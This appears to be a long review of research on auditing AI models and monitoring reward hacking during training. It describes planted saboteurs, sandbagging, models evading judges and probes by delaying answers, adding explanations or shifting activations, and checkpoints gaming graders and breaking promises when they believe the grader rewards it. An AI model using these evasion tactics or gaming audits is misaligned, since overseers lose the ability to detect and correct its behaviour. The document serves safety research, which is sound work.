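Working alone, the automated auditor exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage by the other two, but its overall report left this out, and those two saboteurs' average scores were no higher than those of the benign models. An average can hide such evidence. If 10 transcripts out of 2,100 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. The human researcher succeeded by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

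The choice of benign controls also affected how well the automated auditor appeared to perform. Both benign models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, in a diffuse and erratic way. If the released Claude Sonnet 4.5 had been the control instead, all three saboteurs would have stood out on their average scores, and the auditor would have looked much better. But the two benign models would have stood out too, so a threshold based on that comparison could have produced two false alarms.

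Auditors have a harder time with models that hide what they can do. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify which ones. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' full performance, but it sometimes improved the benign models too, so a higher score after training did not prove that a model had been holding back.

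### AuditBench's 56 models

People can't repeat an auditing game once they know the answers, and a handful of models gives only a rough idea of how good an auditor is. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore built 56 models for automated auditors to investigate. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. They then trained the two models in each pair not to confess, using a different method for each.

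That last step was necessary because many of the models confessed when tested. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, while models trained on conversations did so for about 9%. The more effective training against confession reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each target model 16 times with each set of tools and made up to ten guesses at the end of every investigation. With ordinary conversation alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. This rose to 58.0% with the best tool, which used a helper model to write many openings for the target to continue.

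Within these averages, the agent's success rate varied widely with how the same fault was built into the model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest group, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in only 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary conversation there by more than 2.1 percentage points. An evaluator who tested only the easiest group, where the best tool succeeded 86.6% of the time, would have been far too confident in that tool.

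An agent can also fail to use good evidence from a tool. One model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy. Another tool altered the target's internal activations to make it more honest, and the altered models often admitted to faults they didn't have. The agent followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. These failures are a reason to test the whole auditor, including the person or model that writes the final report.

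AuditBench's success rates measure how often the agent finds a real fault, but not how often it would report a fault in a sound model. Nine wrong guesses don't lower the rate if the tenth is right. Anyone who wants to use such an agent to approve or reject models still needs to run it on benign controls.

### Built models and naturally trained ones

A planted fault can be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's internal representations, while a fault that develops over a long training run may be more diffuse. A model's outputs can also reveal what it was trained on. One AuditBench model had learned to praise only researchers from Anthropic. When the auditor had it write the user's side of a conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the auditor to the behaviour.

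The saboteurs had a similar weakness. When prompted with the words "The next time I'm deployed," one of them continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that this kind of prompting might fail on more realistic saboteurs. The saboteurs also sabotaged some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. A naturally trained model might misbehave less often, or recognise the audit and behave well until it is over.

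The Wordle controls are even narrower. All the certified hacked models learned from scripts that exploited the same flawed score, so they provide little evidence about an exploit that GRPO might discover in another game.

But built models aren't always easier to audit than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained models not to confess, which few developers would do. So the detection rate on built models isn't a strict upper limit on the rate for natural ones. It is more useful for ruling out auditors. An auditor that misses a crude planted fault probably shouldn't approve real models, but catching one isn't enough to show that an auditor is reliable.

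The best remedy is to plant the same fault in several ways, as AuditBench does, and report the worst result along with the average. Checkpoints from training runs that went wrong are also valuable. For example, Zhao and colleagues found a model that had learned from an actual reward to answer mathematics problems with only an opening phrase. That model would make a more natural known-bad control than one fine-tuned on a script.

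### Auditors that fail their own tests

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models do well on SWE-bench Verified partly because they remember the published bug fixes. One of its auditors searched each model answer for an exact line from the real fix and found a match in only 3 of 168, which might suggest that models rarely reproduce fixes from memory.

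Before drawing that conclusion, two of the researchers read a sample of the answers themselves. They agreed that two answers from DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three from GPT-4.1 really had reproduced the fix. The auditor had caught neither of DeepSeek's and one of GPT-4.1's. Some answers in the sample stood for several unread ones, so Yang and colleagues weighted them accordingly. For GPT-4.1, the published weights give an estimated detection rate (sensitivity) of

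$$\frac{1}{1 + 1 + 3.2} = 0.19,$$

and for DeepSeek the estimate is 0.00. The auditor's only two matches for DeepSeek were both false alarms.

Five positive answers are far too few to establish how poor the auditor's sensitivity is. The unweighted 95% intervals for sensitivity run from 0 to 0.84 for DeepSeek and from 0.01 to 0.91 for GPT-4.1. If the auditor had caught 45 of 50 positive answers, the interval would have been about 0.78 to 0.97. But Yang and colleagues had required positive evidence of adequate sensitivity, so an inconclusive test did not count as a pass, and they left the question about memorised fixes unresolved. I think requiring such evidence is the right default for any auditor, although their rule would have been clearer with a numerical threshold.

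Their test had two other weaknesses. They also ran the auditor on deliberately mismatched fixes, and it correctly found nothing, but this easy negative control didn't reveal the false alarms on real answers. The readers didn't know whether an answer came from the benchmark or from a comparison task, but they knew which answers the auditor had flagged, which could have influenced their labels.

Faults can also lie in the software around an auditor. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, examined their own method for testing safety benchmarks. It edits the questions and measures whether a model's score changes only when it should. They found five types of failure that a reader could not have seen in the published numbers, including these:

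- **The edits had no effect.** One type of edit never reached the program that scored two of the benchmarks. An earlier check had missed this because it examined a different file.
- **The score meant the opposite of what it seemed to.** Mistral-7B scored 0.99 on a benchmark of social stereotypes, which looked like excellent fairness. The program had actually counted the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer every time.
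- **A repair added a new bug.** The repaired program compared the probabilities of two words but could read only the 50 most likely words. On most questions neither word was among them, so it fell back on a default answer, and the measured effect of some edits became exactly zero.

A control with a known answer would probably have exposed the reversed score at once, because a model built to prefer stereotypes would have received the top score. The faulty repair is a good reason to rerun every control after each change to an auditor, however small.

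Li and colleagues also wrote a six-point acceptance rule. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark met it, but we can't conclude anything about the benchmarks from this, because two of the six checks were only proposals and so no combination could have passed.

### High detection rates and false alarms

AI auditors can do much better than this on some kinds of misconduct. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a collection of agent transcripts with human labels for cheating and other misbehaviour. METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad transcripts while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated the tests with newer models. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest model caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging.

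These results correspond to $s = 0.95$, with $f$ close to zero for reward hacking and about 0.20 for sandbagging. In one case, OpenAI's o3 changed the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass, and every monitor Hall and Thompson tried detected the change.

Even a 5% false alarm rate can be a problem when misconduct is rare. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 transcripts, 1% of which contain cheating. A monitor that catches all 1,000 cases but also flags 5% of the 99,000 honest transcripts will raise 4,950 false alarms, so reviewers will read about five honest transcripts for every bad one. If 10% of the transcripts contained cheating, the same monitor would raise 4,500 false alarms and catch 10,000 real cases, so reviewers would read fewer than one honest transcript for every two bad ones.

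A stricter threshold for raising an alarm would reduce the reviewers' work but miss more cheating. Hall and Thompson conclude that the monitors they tested can't feasibly catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. False alarms matter less for an estimate, because an evaluator who knows how often they occur can subtract them.

The false positive rate has to be accurate, though, when misconduct is rare. In the example with 1% cheating, suppose the monitor flags 6% of the company's honest transcripts, but the evaluator still uses the 5% measured on MALT. The corrected estimate is then about 2%, twice the true figure. An error of this size in the false positive rate is plausible, since honest work in a company may look quite different from the tasks in MALT.

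The detection rates might not carry over either. METR notes that MALT's natural examples of concerning behaviour are few and lack diversity. For most of the sandbagging examples, researchers told models to sabotage a task, then edited the instruction out of the models' reasoning. METR also found that monitors needed to see the reasoning to detect sandbagging well. Seeing it made little difference for reward hacking, probably because the cheating is visible in the code.

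A test with controls could reveal two practical problems early. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts, so an acceptance rule should specify how to count refusals. When METR used AI agents to investigate a security incident, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. An evaluator could test for this with known-bad transcripts in which the agent offers an innocent explanation.

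Developers who train their own auditors also need benign controls during training. Rosu and Wang first rewarded an auditor for concerning findings, or for identifying behaviours planted in the models it investigated. It learned to manufacture alarming findings and to state conclusions it hadn't established. They then had a judge compare pairs of investigations, and used models with no planted behaviour for half of each training batch. The resulting auditor, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on audit quality (72.7 against 68.0) and scored 99.6 for avoiding false alarms. Rosu and Wang found that the comparison-based reward didn't keep false alarms low without the benign models.

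## Using an auditor in training without teaching the model to satisfy it

Once an auditor has passed its controls, the developer still has to decide whether to use its verdicts in training. Suppose a model has begun to cheat on its coding tests, and a monitor catches most of the cheating. The developer can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the monitor flags an answer, so that cheating earns less reward. Or the developer can leave the reward alone and use the monitor only to measure how often the model cheats.

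The best argument for keeping the monitor out of training is that training on its verdict changes what the verdict means. With a penalty in place, a model can earn more reward either by cheating less or by cheating in ways the monitor misses, and flags become rarer in both cases. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) drew attention to this problem in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, where they penalised a model when a monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that comes before an answer. Zhou and Tao (2026) recount in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the visible evidence could disappear faster than the cheating.

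But cheating that nobody penalises tends to grow. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B ten times on hard coding problems with a loophole and no monitor, and all ten runs ended in reward hacking. Training a model to cheat on one task can also change its behaviour on others. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to exploit coding tests. Its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although its training didn't reward sycophancy. Keeping the monitor out of training would therefore keep the developer's measurements accurate, but could make the model unfit for use.

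People disagree most about monitors that read a model's internal activations, because researchers hope to use the same tools to understand models they can't trust. Critics have called training on such tools "the most forbidden technique". *It Is Reasonable to Research How to Use Model Internals in Training* (Nanda, 2026) responds to criticism of the company Goodfire for investing in this area. Nanda doesn't know whether using the method on frontier models would be good overall, but thinks it could plausibly be very helpful for safety, so it would be a mistake not to do the research to find out. Nanda also sees no imminent risk, because the method would be very awkward to add to current frontier training systems. Several experiments from late 2026 now bear on whether using it would be good overall.

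### Near-zero monitor scores in hacked runs

Zhou and Tao trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short Python tasks. They rewarded each program for passing one visible test and used hidden tests to check whether it worked. When the model cheated, it usually wrote the visible test's expected answer into the program. Without a monitor, 98.4% of the final outputs passed the visible test but failed a hidden one.

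Two of the monitors tested whether the model settled on an answer early. A model that copies the expected answer doesn't need to reason first, so it can often give the same answer after very little of its reasoning. One monitor cut the reasoning short at five points, had the model answer four times from each, and measured how often those answers matched the final one. The other cut the reasoning only once, a quarter of the way through. A third monitor was an activation probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input.

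Before training, Zhou and Tao tested the monitors on 256 outputs, half of them hacked, and calculated each monitor's AUROC. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen hacked output a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probe had an AUROC of 0.775, the five-cut monitor 0.751 and the single-cut monitor 0.732, and all three passed. A language model judge got 0.505 and failed. The researchers then trained three models against each passing monitor, changing only the random seed between them.

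| Monitor used in training | Median monitor score at the end | Hacked share of outputs, by run |
|---|---|---|
| Five cuts | 0 in every run | 15.6%, 93.8%, 88.3% |
| One cut | 0 in every run | 93.0%, 13.3%, 9.4% |
| Activation probe | About 0.000000001 | 95.3%, 96.9%, 96.1% |

Each of the two monitors of early commitment gave the same median score whether 9% or 94% of the outputs were hacked. The mean didn't track hacking either. Under the single-cut monitor, it was lowest for the run with by far the most hacking (0.020, compared with 0.127 and 0.154).

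The hacked models had learned to put off their answers. In one run, all 128 final outputs opened with nearly the same sentence about reading the test cases carefully, and almost all the hacked ones then copied the visible answer anyway. The penalty had made delay an easy way out. If $\psi$ is an output's score for early commitment, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score in its GRPO group, the training reward was

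$$R_{\text{train}} = R_{\text{env}} - \max\!\left(\frac{\psi - \mu}{\sigma},\, 0\right),$$

where $R_{\text{env}}$ is the ordinary reward. Only outputs that committed earlier than their group's average lost anything, so a model could always gain by committing later. The training log was no help either. Because the formula measures each output against its own group, the average penalty stayed between 0.17 and 0.26 in all six runs, hacked or not.

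The probe's score was near zero because the training software read it at the wrong position. Zhou and Tao had validated the probe at the end of the model's code, but during training the software read it after adding a question about whether the model had responded truthfully and the answer "Yes". The score there was close to zero from the first recorded step, so the model hadn't learned to lower it. These three runs therefore can't show whether a probe read at the right position would have worked. Running a few known hacked outputs through the monitor inside the training software should have exposed the fault, because the probe had given such outputs an average score of 0.80 in the offline test.

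Three runs per monitor are enough to show that models with the same score can behave very differently, but not to estimate how often training goes wrong. Even the runs with the least hacking were still cheating when training stopped at step 120, and they might have got worse. Zhou and Tao used only a weak penalty for moving away from the starting model. They note that in earlier experiments by Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), models did behave honestly when both that penalty and the monitor's penalty were strong enough.

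### Why correlated errors are worse than random ones

A monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 ranks about one pair in four wrongly. Wong and colleagues tested whether a more accurate monitor would solve the problem, using three environments where Qwen3-4B learns to hack without being prompted or fine-tuned to do so. They repeated each experiment with ten seeds. In the coding environment, the model can replace the function that runs its tests. In medical chat, agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion earns half the reward of a correct answer. In the third environment, the model writes short biographies, and the reward gives double weight to the number of factual claims, so inventing facts raises the reward.

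In the coding environment, Wong and colleagues' judge, Qwen3 235B, classified about 86% of test answers correctly before training, and their probe about 76%. During training, any answer the monitor flagged lost as many points as a correct program earns, but most runs still ended in hacking.

The researchers also simulated monitors by randomly flipping 10% or 30% of the true labels. These simulated monitors suppressed hacking at least as well as real ones with the same or higher measured accuracy, and the models trained with them were at least as good at programming.

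The rewards explain why a 90% accurate monitor can work if its errors are random. A program that passes earns 3.5 points, 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, and a flag costs 3.0. A hack therefore earns, on average,

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

By the time hacking usually takes off, the model can solve about 35% of the problems honestly. If the monitor wrongly flags a tenth of its honest attempts, trying earns about

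$$0.5 + 0.35 \times 3.0 - 0.1 \times 3.0 = 1.25.$$

A hack earns 0.8 on average however the model writes it, because the monitor's mistakes don't depend on the text. A different monitor might also miss 10% of hacks, but always the ones with a reassuring explanation after the code. In an offline test, the two monitors would have the same accuracy. In training, hacks with an explanation would earn 3.5 and other hacks 0.5, so GRPO would make the explanations more common. Once every hack had one, the monitor would catch none of them, and hacking would earn 3.5, compared with 1.25 for trying.

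Enough random errors still do harm. By the same arithmetic, a monitor with random errors and 70% accuracy makes a hack worth 1.4 points and an honest attempt 0.65. With these rewards and a random monitor of accuracy $a$, an honest attempt scores higher on average than a hack only if the model solves more than $2(1-a)$ of the problems, which is 20% at 90% accuracy and 60% at 70%. Gupta and Joshi also found that random errors can lower a model's final accuracy when the training budget is fixed, and how much depends strongly on the model.

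An auditor's error that a model could learn to exploit can also become harmless if the auditor makes it only some of the time. Egashira and colleagues returned to their auditor that accepted any answer containing the word "python", which had made accuracy collapse. When it accepted such answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. Presumably, a model that can learn to give right answers gets more reward by doing so, because right answers are always rewarded and the trick works only half the time.

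### How the models got past judges and probes

When the judge was part of the reward, more of the hacks included material that made them look legitimate. Explanations followed the code in 29% of hacks, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs, and printed test cases with labels appeared in 21%, compared with 5%. The judge's prompt had warned it not to treat explanations as faithful. Each feature correlated only very weakly with lower judge accuracy on hacks (about −0.03), so these features probably explain only a small part of the judge's failure.

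A judge's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would hold up during training. GLM 5.1 is a more capable model than Qwen3 235B but was no more accurate beforehand (85.2% against 85.7%). Even so, models trained with GLM as the judge solved 19.4% of the test problems, against 12.7% for those trained with Qwen. Having the judge reason before scoring helped Qwen and made GLM worse.

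The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first wrote hacks that the probe already misjudged. Its activations shifted only after hacking had become common, so that the probe gave lower scores to the same text. Wong and colleagues distinguished these stages by running the trained model's answers through the original model and comparing the probe's scores on the two sets of activations. The shift in activations is more worrying, because other tools that read activations might also stop working and the answers might give no sign of it. In these experiments, the shift was mostly confined to the layer that the probe monitored and a nearby one.

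A probe trained on hacks from the same environment did much better and suppressed hacking. On the three seeds that had supplied its training examples, the activations did not shift. On seven new seeds, they shifted about as much as with the ordinary probe, though hacking stayed under control. Most developers can't afford to complete a large training run just to collect hacks and then repeat it with the same seed.

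Further training may undo some concealment. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned to pass visible tests while hiding its failures from a monitor of its written reasoning. Training the model to make its reasoning easier to monitor made the monitor more useful. Longer reasoning explains little of the improvement, because the monitor caught only 3.9% of hacks by a control model trained to write about as much. However, a developer would have to know that the model was concealing something before trying this.

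### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A developer can drop a flagged answer from the training update instead of penalising it. Wong and colleagues call this screening. It gives the model less information about what the monitor accepts. When the monitor was a probe, screening prevented any shift in activations, although models still found hacks that the probe missed. Screening brought no benefit when the monitor was a judge.

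Screening hacks out of the training data can fail to prevent hacking even when the screen makes no errors. When Wong and colleagues used the true labels to discard every hack, four of the ten runs still ended in hacking. They had counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the test function and didn't solve the problem. Correct programs that replaced the function stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the tampering. A monitor used for screening should therefore flag any tampering with the tests, even when the program is correct.

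Penalties discourage hacking directly, but they can be too weak or too strong. When the penalty was half the reward for a correct program, or the monitor rarely flagged anything, the models still learned to hack. When the penalty was twice that reward and rose with the monitor's suspicion score, the models in 40% of runs stopped trying to solve the problems. They mostly wrote short, valid programs that did nothing useful, because the monitor didn't flag them.

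Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. Without one, all runs on the hard set ended in hacking, compared with 60% on an easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later. This fits the arithmetic above, because an honest attempt is worth more when the model can solve more of the problems.

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography environments. They lowered the threshold for raising a flag, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and used either a more capable judge or a probe with screening. These are the changes in the hacking rate compared with unmonitored training:

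| Environment | Improved judge | Improved probe |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | −23.2 points | −22.4 points |
| Biographies | −86.2 points | −9 points |

In medical chat, both monitors reduced sycophancy to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. The probe did so even though, at its new threshold, it had wrongly flagged 48% of the honest answers in a test set. A monitor with that many false alarms would be useless for establishing that a particular answer cheated, but it can still work for screening if enough honest answers remain for the model to learn from.

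The biography probe shows how errors can change during training. It caught 68% of the hacks in its test set but only about 30% of those that emerged as hacking increased rapidly. The improved judge suppressed hacking in the biography task but only partly recovered the accuracy lost to the loophole. The biographies were 32% correct, compared with 11% without a monitor and 49% for a model trained without the loophole. These results come from one small model that answered without written reasoning, so larger models might find better ways around the same monitors.

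### Training the auditor against a hacker

Developers can also look for a monitor's correlated errors before the main training run. Beigi and colleagues propose a method called Adversarial Reward Auditing, in which a hacker model learns to get high scores from a reward model while avoiding detection by an auditor. The reward model is trained on human preferences to score answers. The auditor learns from the reward model's activations to distinguish the hacker's exploits from good answers. It also keeps training on old exploits that it missed, so that it can still detect them later.

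The researchers then freeze the auditor and train the real model. They multiply each reward $R$ by the auditor's confidence $A$ that the answer is genuine, raised to a power $\gamma$:

$$R_{\text{gated}} = R \cdot A^{\gamma}.$$

The auditor's average confidence was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer at the first level keeps 79% of its reward and one at the second keeps 4%. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows:

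| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Ordinary training | Reward model retrained on the hacker's answers | Adversarial Reward Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Average length of summaries, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Gaming of coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |

The retrained reward model had learned from the same hacker's answers, so the difference between the last two columns is good evidence that the auditor itself helps. Judged by how much gaming remained, which matters most, the auditor helped least with code, where the model still gamed the tests in nearly a fifth of cases.

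How well this kind of auditor works also depends on which exploits its hacker practised. An auditor trained on sycophancy detected padded answers fairly well, and vice versa (AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77). Transfer to or from code gaming was weaker, with an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. Beigi and colleagues think the frozen auditor is safe because ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the hacker did. That's plausible for a similar model and a run of similar length, but a stronger model, or one trained for much longer, could still find an exploit the hacker never tried.

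Reducing a hack's reward may also not be enough to discourage it. In GRPO, if a hack still gets a slightly higher reward than an honest failure, it has a positive advantage whenever every other response in its group is an honest failure, so training continues to reinforce it.

### Using a limited number of strong checks

Sometimes a reliable check exists but takes too much time or money to run on every answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, worked out how to use a limited number of such checks in GRPO. They ran the reliable check only on answers that had passed a weaker auditor that could run on every answer. The trainer must then decide which of those answers to check and what reward to give a hack that the check catches.

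As with empty answers on hard problems, GRPO reinforces an uncaught hack most when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, the hack's advantage is 3.75 when it is the only answer that passes and 0.56 when 12 answers pass. A strong check therefore tends to help most in groups with few passes. Li and colleagues check whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until the budget runs out.

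In a group with four hacks and 12 honest failures, the hacks have an advantage of +1.68 before the strong check is applied. If the check catches them and they get the ordinary failure reward, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack $2b - a$, where $a$ is the reward for passing and $b$ the reward for failing. In Wong and colleagues' coding environment, this is $2 \times 0.5 - 3.5 = -2.5$. The hacks' advantage becomes −1.68, so the update discourages them as strongly as it would have encouraged them if they hadn't been caught.

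In that environment, Li and colleagues started from a model that was already hacking in 24% of its answers and trained it for 40 more steps. Every method in this table gave caught hacks the lower reward:

| Passes that got the strong check | Hacked share of answers in the last ten steps |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| A third, chosen one by one at random | 46% to 56% |
| A third, in whole groups chosen at random | 36% to 52% |
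| A third, in groups with the fewest passes first | Near zero in all three seeds |

The successful method also used about half as many checks as the random methods, because it checked a fixed share of the passes and there were fewer passes once the hacking stopped.

Choosing the right groups to check was not enough unless caught hacks also got a lower reward than ordinary failures. When both got the same reward, checking the eight groups with the fewest passes left 46% of answers hacked, no better than checking eight random groups (42%). Even checking every pass left between 1.4% and 21.1% hacked across three seeds. The number of checks also mattered. Checking 10% of passes failed in both seeds tested, and checking 20% succeeded in both.

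Before training, a developer can get a fair idea of whether such a plan will work. Li and colleagues applied each plan to a fixed sample of the starting model's answers and added up the advantages that hacks would receive. A negative total means the first update should push against hacking. The sign of the total correctly predicted whether hacking would disappear or persist in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which the researchers had recorded a prediction in advance. The size of the total was less useful, and one plan that made it more negative throughout training ended with more hacking.

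The low-pass method reduced checking with little loss of competence. On the arithmetic puzzles from *Countdown-Code*, its models scored within about two points of fully audited models on new problems, with 28% as many checks. Another method checked random groups and scaled up their corrections to make up for the unchecked groups. Its average update matched that of a full audit, but individual updates varied much more, and its models scored 8.0 to 11.5 points below those trained with the low-pass method.

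This method depends on the strong check being reliable. Li and colleagues point out that training would push the model towards any blind spots the check has. They also tested only small models over short periods, so nobody knows whether the hacking would come back later.

### A rule for choosing

Developers should first try to remove the loophole. Wong and colleagues stress that monitoring is no substitute for a carefully designed environment, and a model can't learn to hide a hack that no longer earns reward. In a pilot run, the auditor should only observe. If it finds that the model is exploiting a check, developers should repair the check and start again. If hacking stays rare and an independent check confirms this, they should keep the auditor out of the reward, since there is little to gain by adding it.

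If hacking keeps growing and a reliable strong check exists, developers should add that check to training. They should use it first on groups with few passes and give caught hacks a lower reward than honest failures. Li and colleagues' 20% budget is a reasonable starting point, but the sum of the hacks' advantages is a better guide for a new environment.

If the only option is a fallible monitor, developers can test it by finding the style of hack it misses most often and calculating what that style would earn. With the rewards in the coding environment, a hack that the monitor misses with probability $f$ earns $0.5 + 3f$ on average, which is less than the 1.25 for an honest attempt only if $f$ is below 0.25. A monitor that misses 10% of hacks overall but 60% of those with an explanation would fail this test, and would need to be improved before training or left out. A monitor that passes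 still needs a capable judge with penalties or a probe with screening, along with enough problems that the model can solve honestly.

Whatever the developer trains on, a second auditor should provide an independent check and have no influence on the reward, the choice of checkpoint or the decision to stop training. It should also work differently from the first. When Wong and colleagues' models learned to get past one judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges not used in training fell by 30% to 34% on the same runs. A monitor of the model's written reasoning may not be a safe choice either. Drori, Marks and colleagues (2026) found that training on outputs alone can make the reasoning less revealing, even if no monitor reads it during training. Hidden tests that run the code, or people who check whether the answers are right, are less likely to share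 the first auditor's weaknesses.

If the second auditor finds hacks that the first one passed and the developer trains again, the next model will need a new second auditor, just as it would need new hidden tests.

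## Keeping the model from recognising or preparing for the audit

When a model exploits a faulty check, the audited work is bad, and a better auditor would fail it. A model can also pass by doing good work only when it infers that it is being tested, and a better auditor doesn't help with that. Suppose a coding model works honestly on 98% of the tasks it takes for tests and on 60% of all others, and that the audited tasks are the only ones that look like tests. An auditor that never makes a mistake will report a pass rate of 98%, and an independent check of the same outputs will confirm it, but the rate for unaudited work is 60%.

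*Loss of oversight*, a post about a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, calls this evaluation gaming and warns that it already threatens the validity of some alignment audits. A model doesn't need human-like motives to do it. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) explains that a system only has to behave as if it were reasoning strategically, and refers to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

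### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

A model that adapts to its auditor needs some idea of what the auditor rewards, and developers can measure how much its behaviour depends on that idea. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the model-testing organisation Apollo Research, describe a way to do this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, which OpenAI published in July. They call a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader (whatever scores its work) and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards.

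Reward-seeking and reward hacking can occur separately. A model may reward hack by skipping difficult tests out of habit, without representing a grader. A reward-seeking model may do excellent work as long as it expects the grader to reward it. In one test, a late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 had to generate a random odd number. Stray metadata in the prompt indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

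Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement because a capable model may recognise the conflict itself as a test. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), includes a case in which GPT-5.5 did this and wrote its code in the user's preferred style instead of the grader's.

The researchers therefore left the prompt alone and changed the model's beliefs, by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy of the model learned that OpenAI's grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents covered only what each party prefers and never how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did the same coding tasks. For a feature $x$, a grader $G$ and an opposing party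 $D$, the measure is

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_x(G_x, D_{\neg x}) - \text{rate}_x(G_{\neg x}, D_x).$$

The first term is how often $x$ appears in the work of the copy that believes the grader prefers $x$, and the second is how often it appears in the other copy's work. A gap of 100 points means the model always wrote what it believed the grader preferred, and a negative gap means it leaned towards the opposing party's preference. The opposing party is necessary because, in early trials without one, models tended to assume that other parties shared the preference they had just learned about, so nobody could tell whom a model was trying to please.

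Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a run that trained o3's capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, the gap grew from the early to the late checkpoints, whether the party opposing the grader was users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU regulation. The gap changed much less when two of those parties opposed each other and no grader was involved. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders in particular, though the rise was clear on only two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

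They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain tool, and then had to do a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
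|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before this fine-tuning, and it became mostly honest only after learning that the grader rewards honesty. An audit of promise-keeping would have given it a pass rate of 91% when it held that belief and 13% when it held the other belief. The 91% would be an accurate count of kept promises but a poor predictor of what the model would do under a different grader. A second evaluation, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

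These figures don't carry over to released models, because the checkpoints had no safety training, all came from one run and did mostly short tasks. The experiment changed what the model believed the grader wanted, not whether it believed a grader was present. Højmark and colleagues didn't directly measure whether such honesty would disappear in unaudited work, though that is a reasonable worry.

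The method did fairly well on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained two models to hack coding tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b trained to hack and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, which Redwood thought had absorbed the hacking less strongly, the gaps were 15 and 2 points respectively. But a model the researchers had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. A small gap is also hard to interpret, since the method needed a lot of tuning before it worked, and a model that hadn't absorbed the documents would look much like one with no tendency to favour graders.

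### Making an audit look like real work

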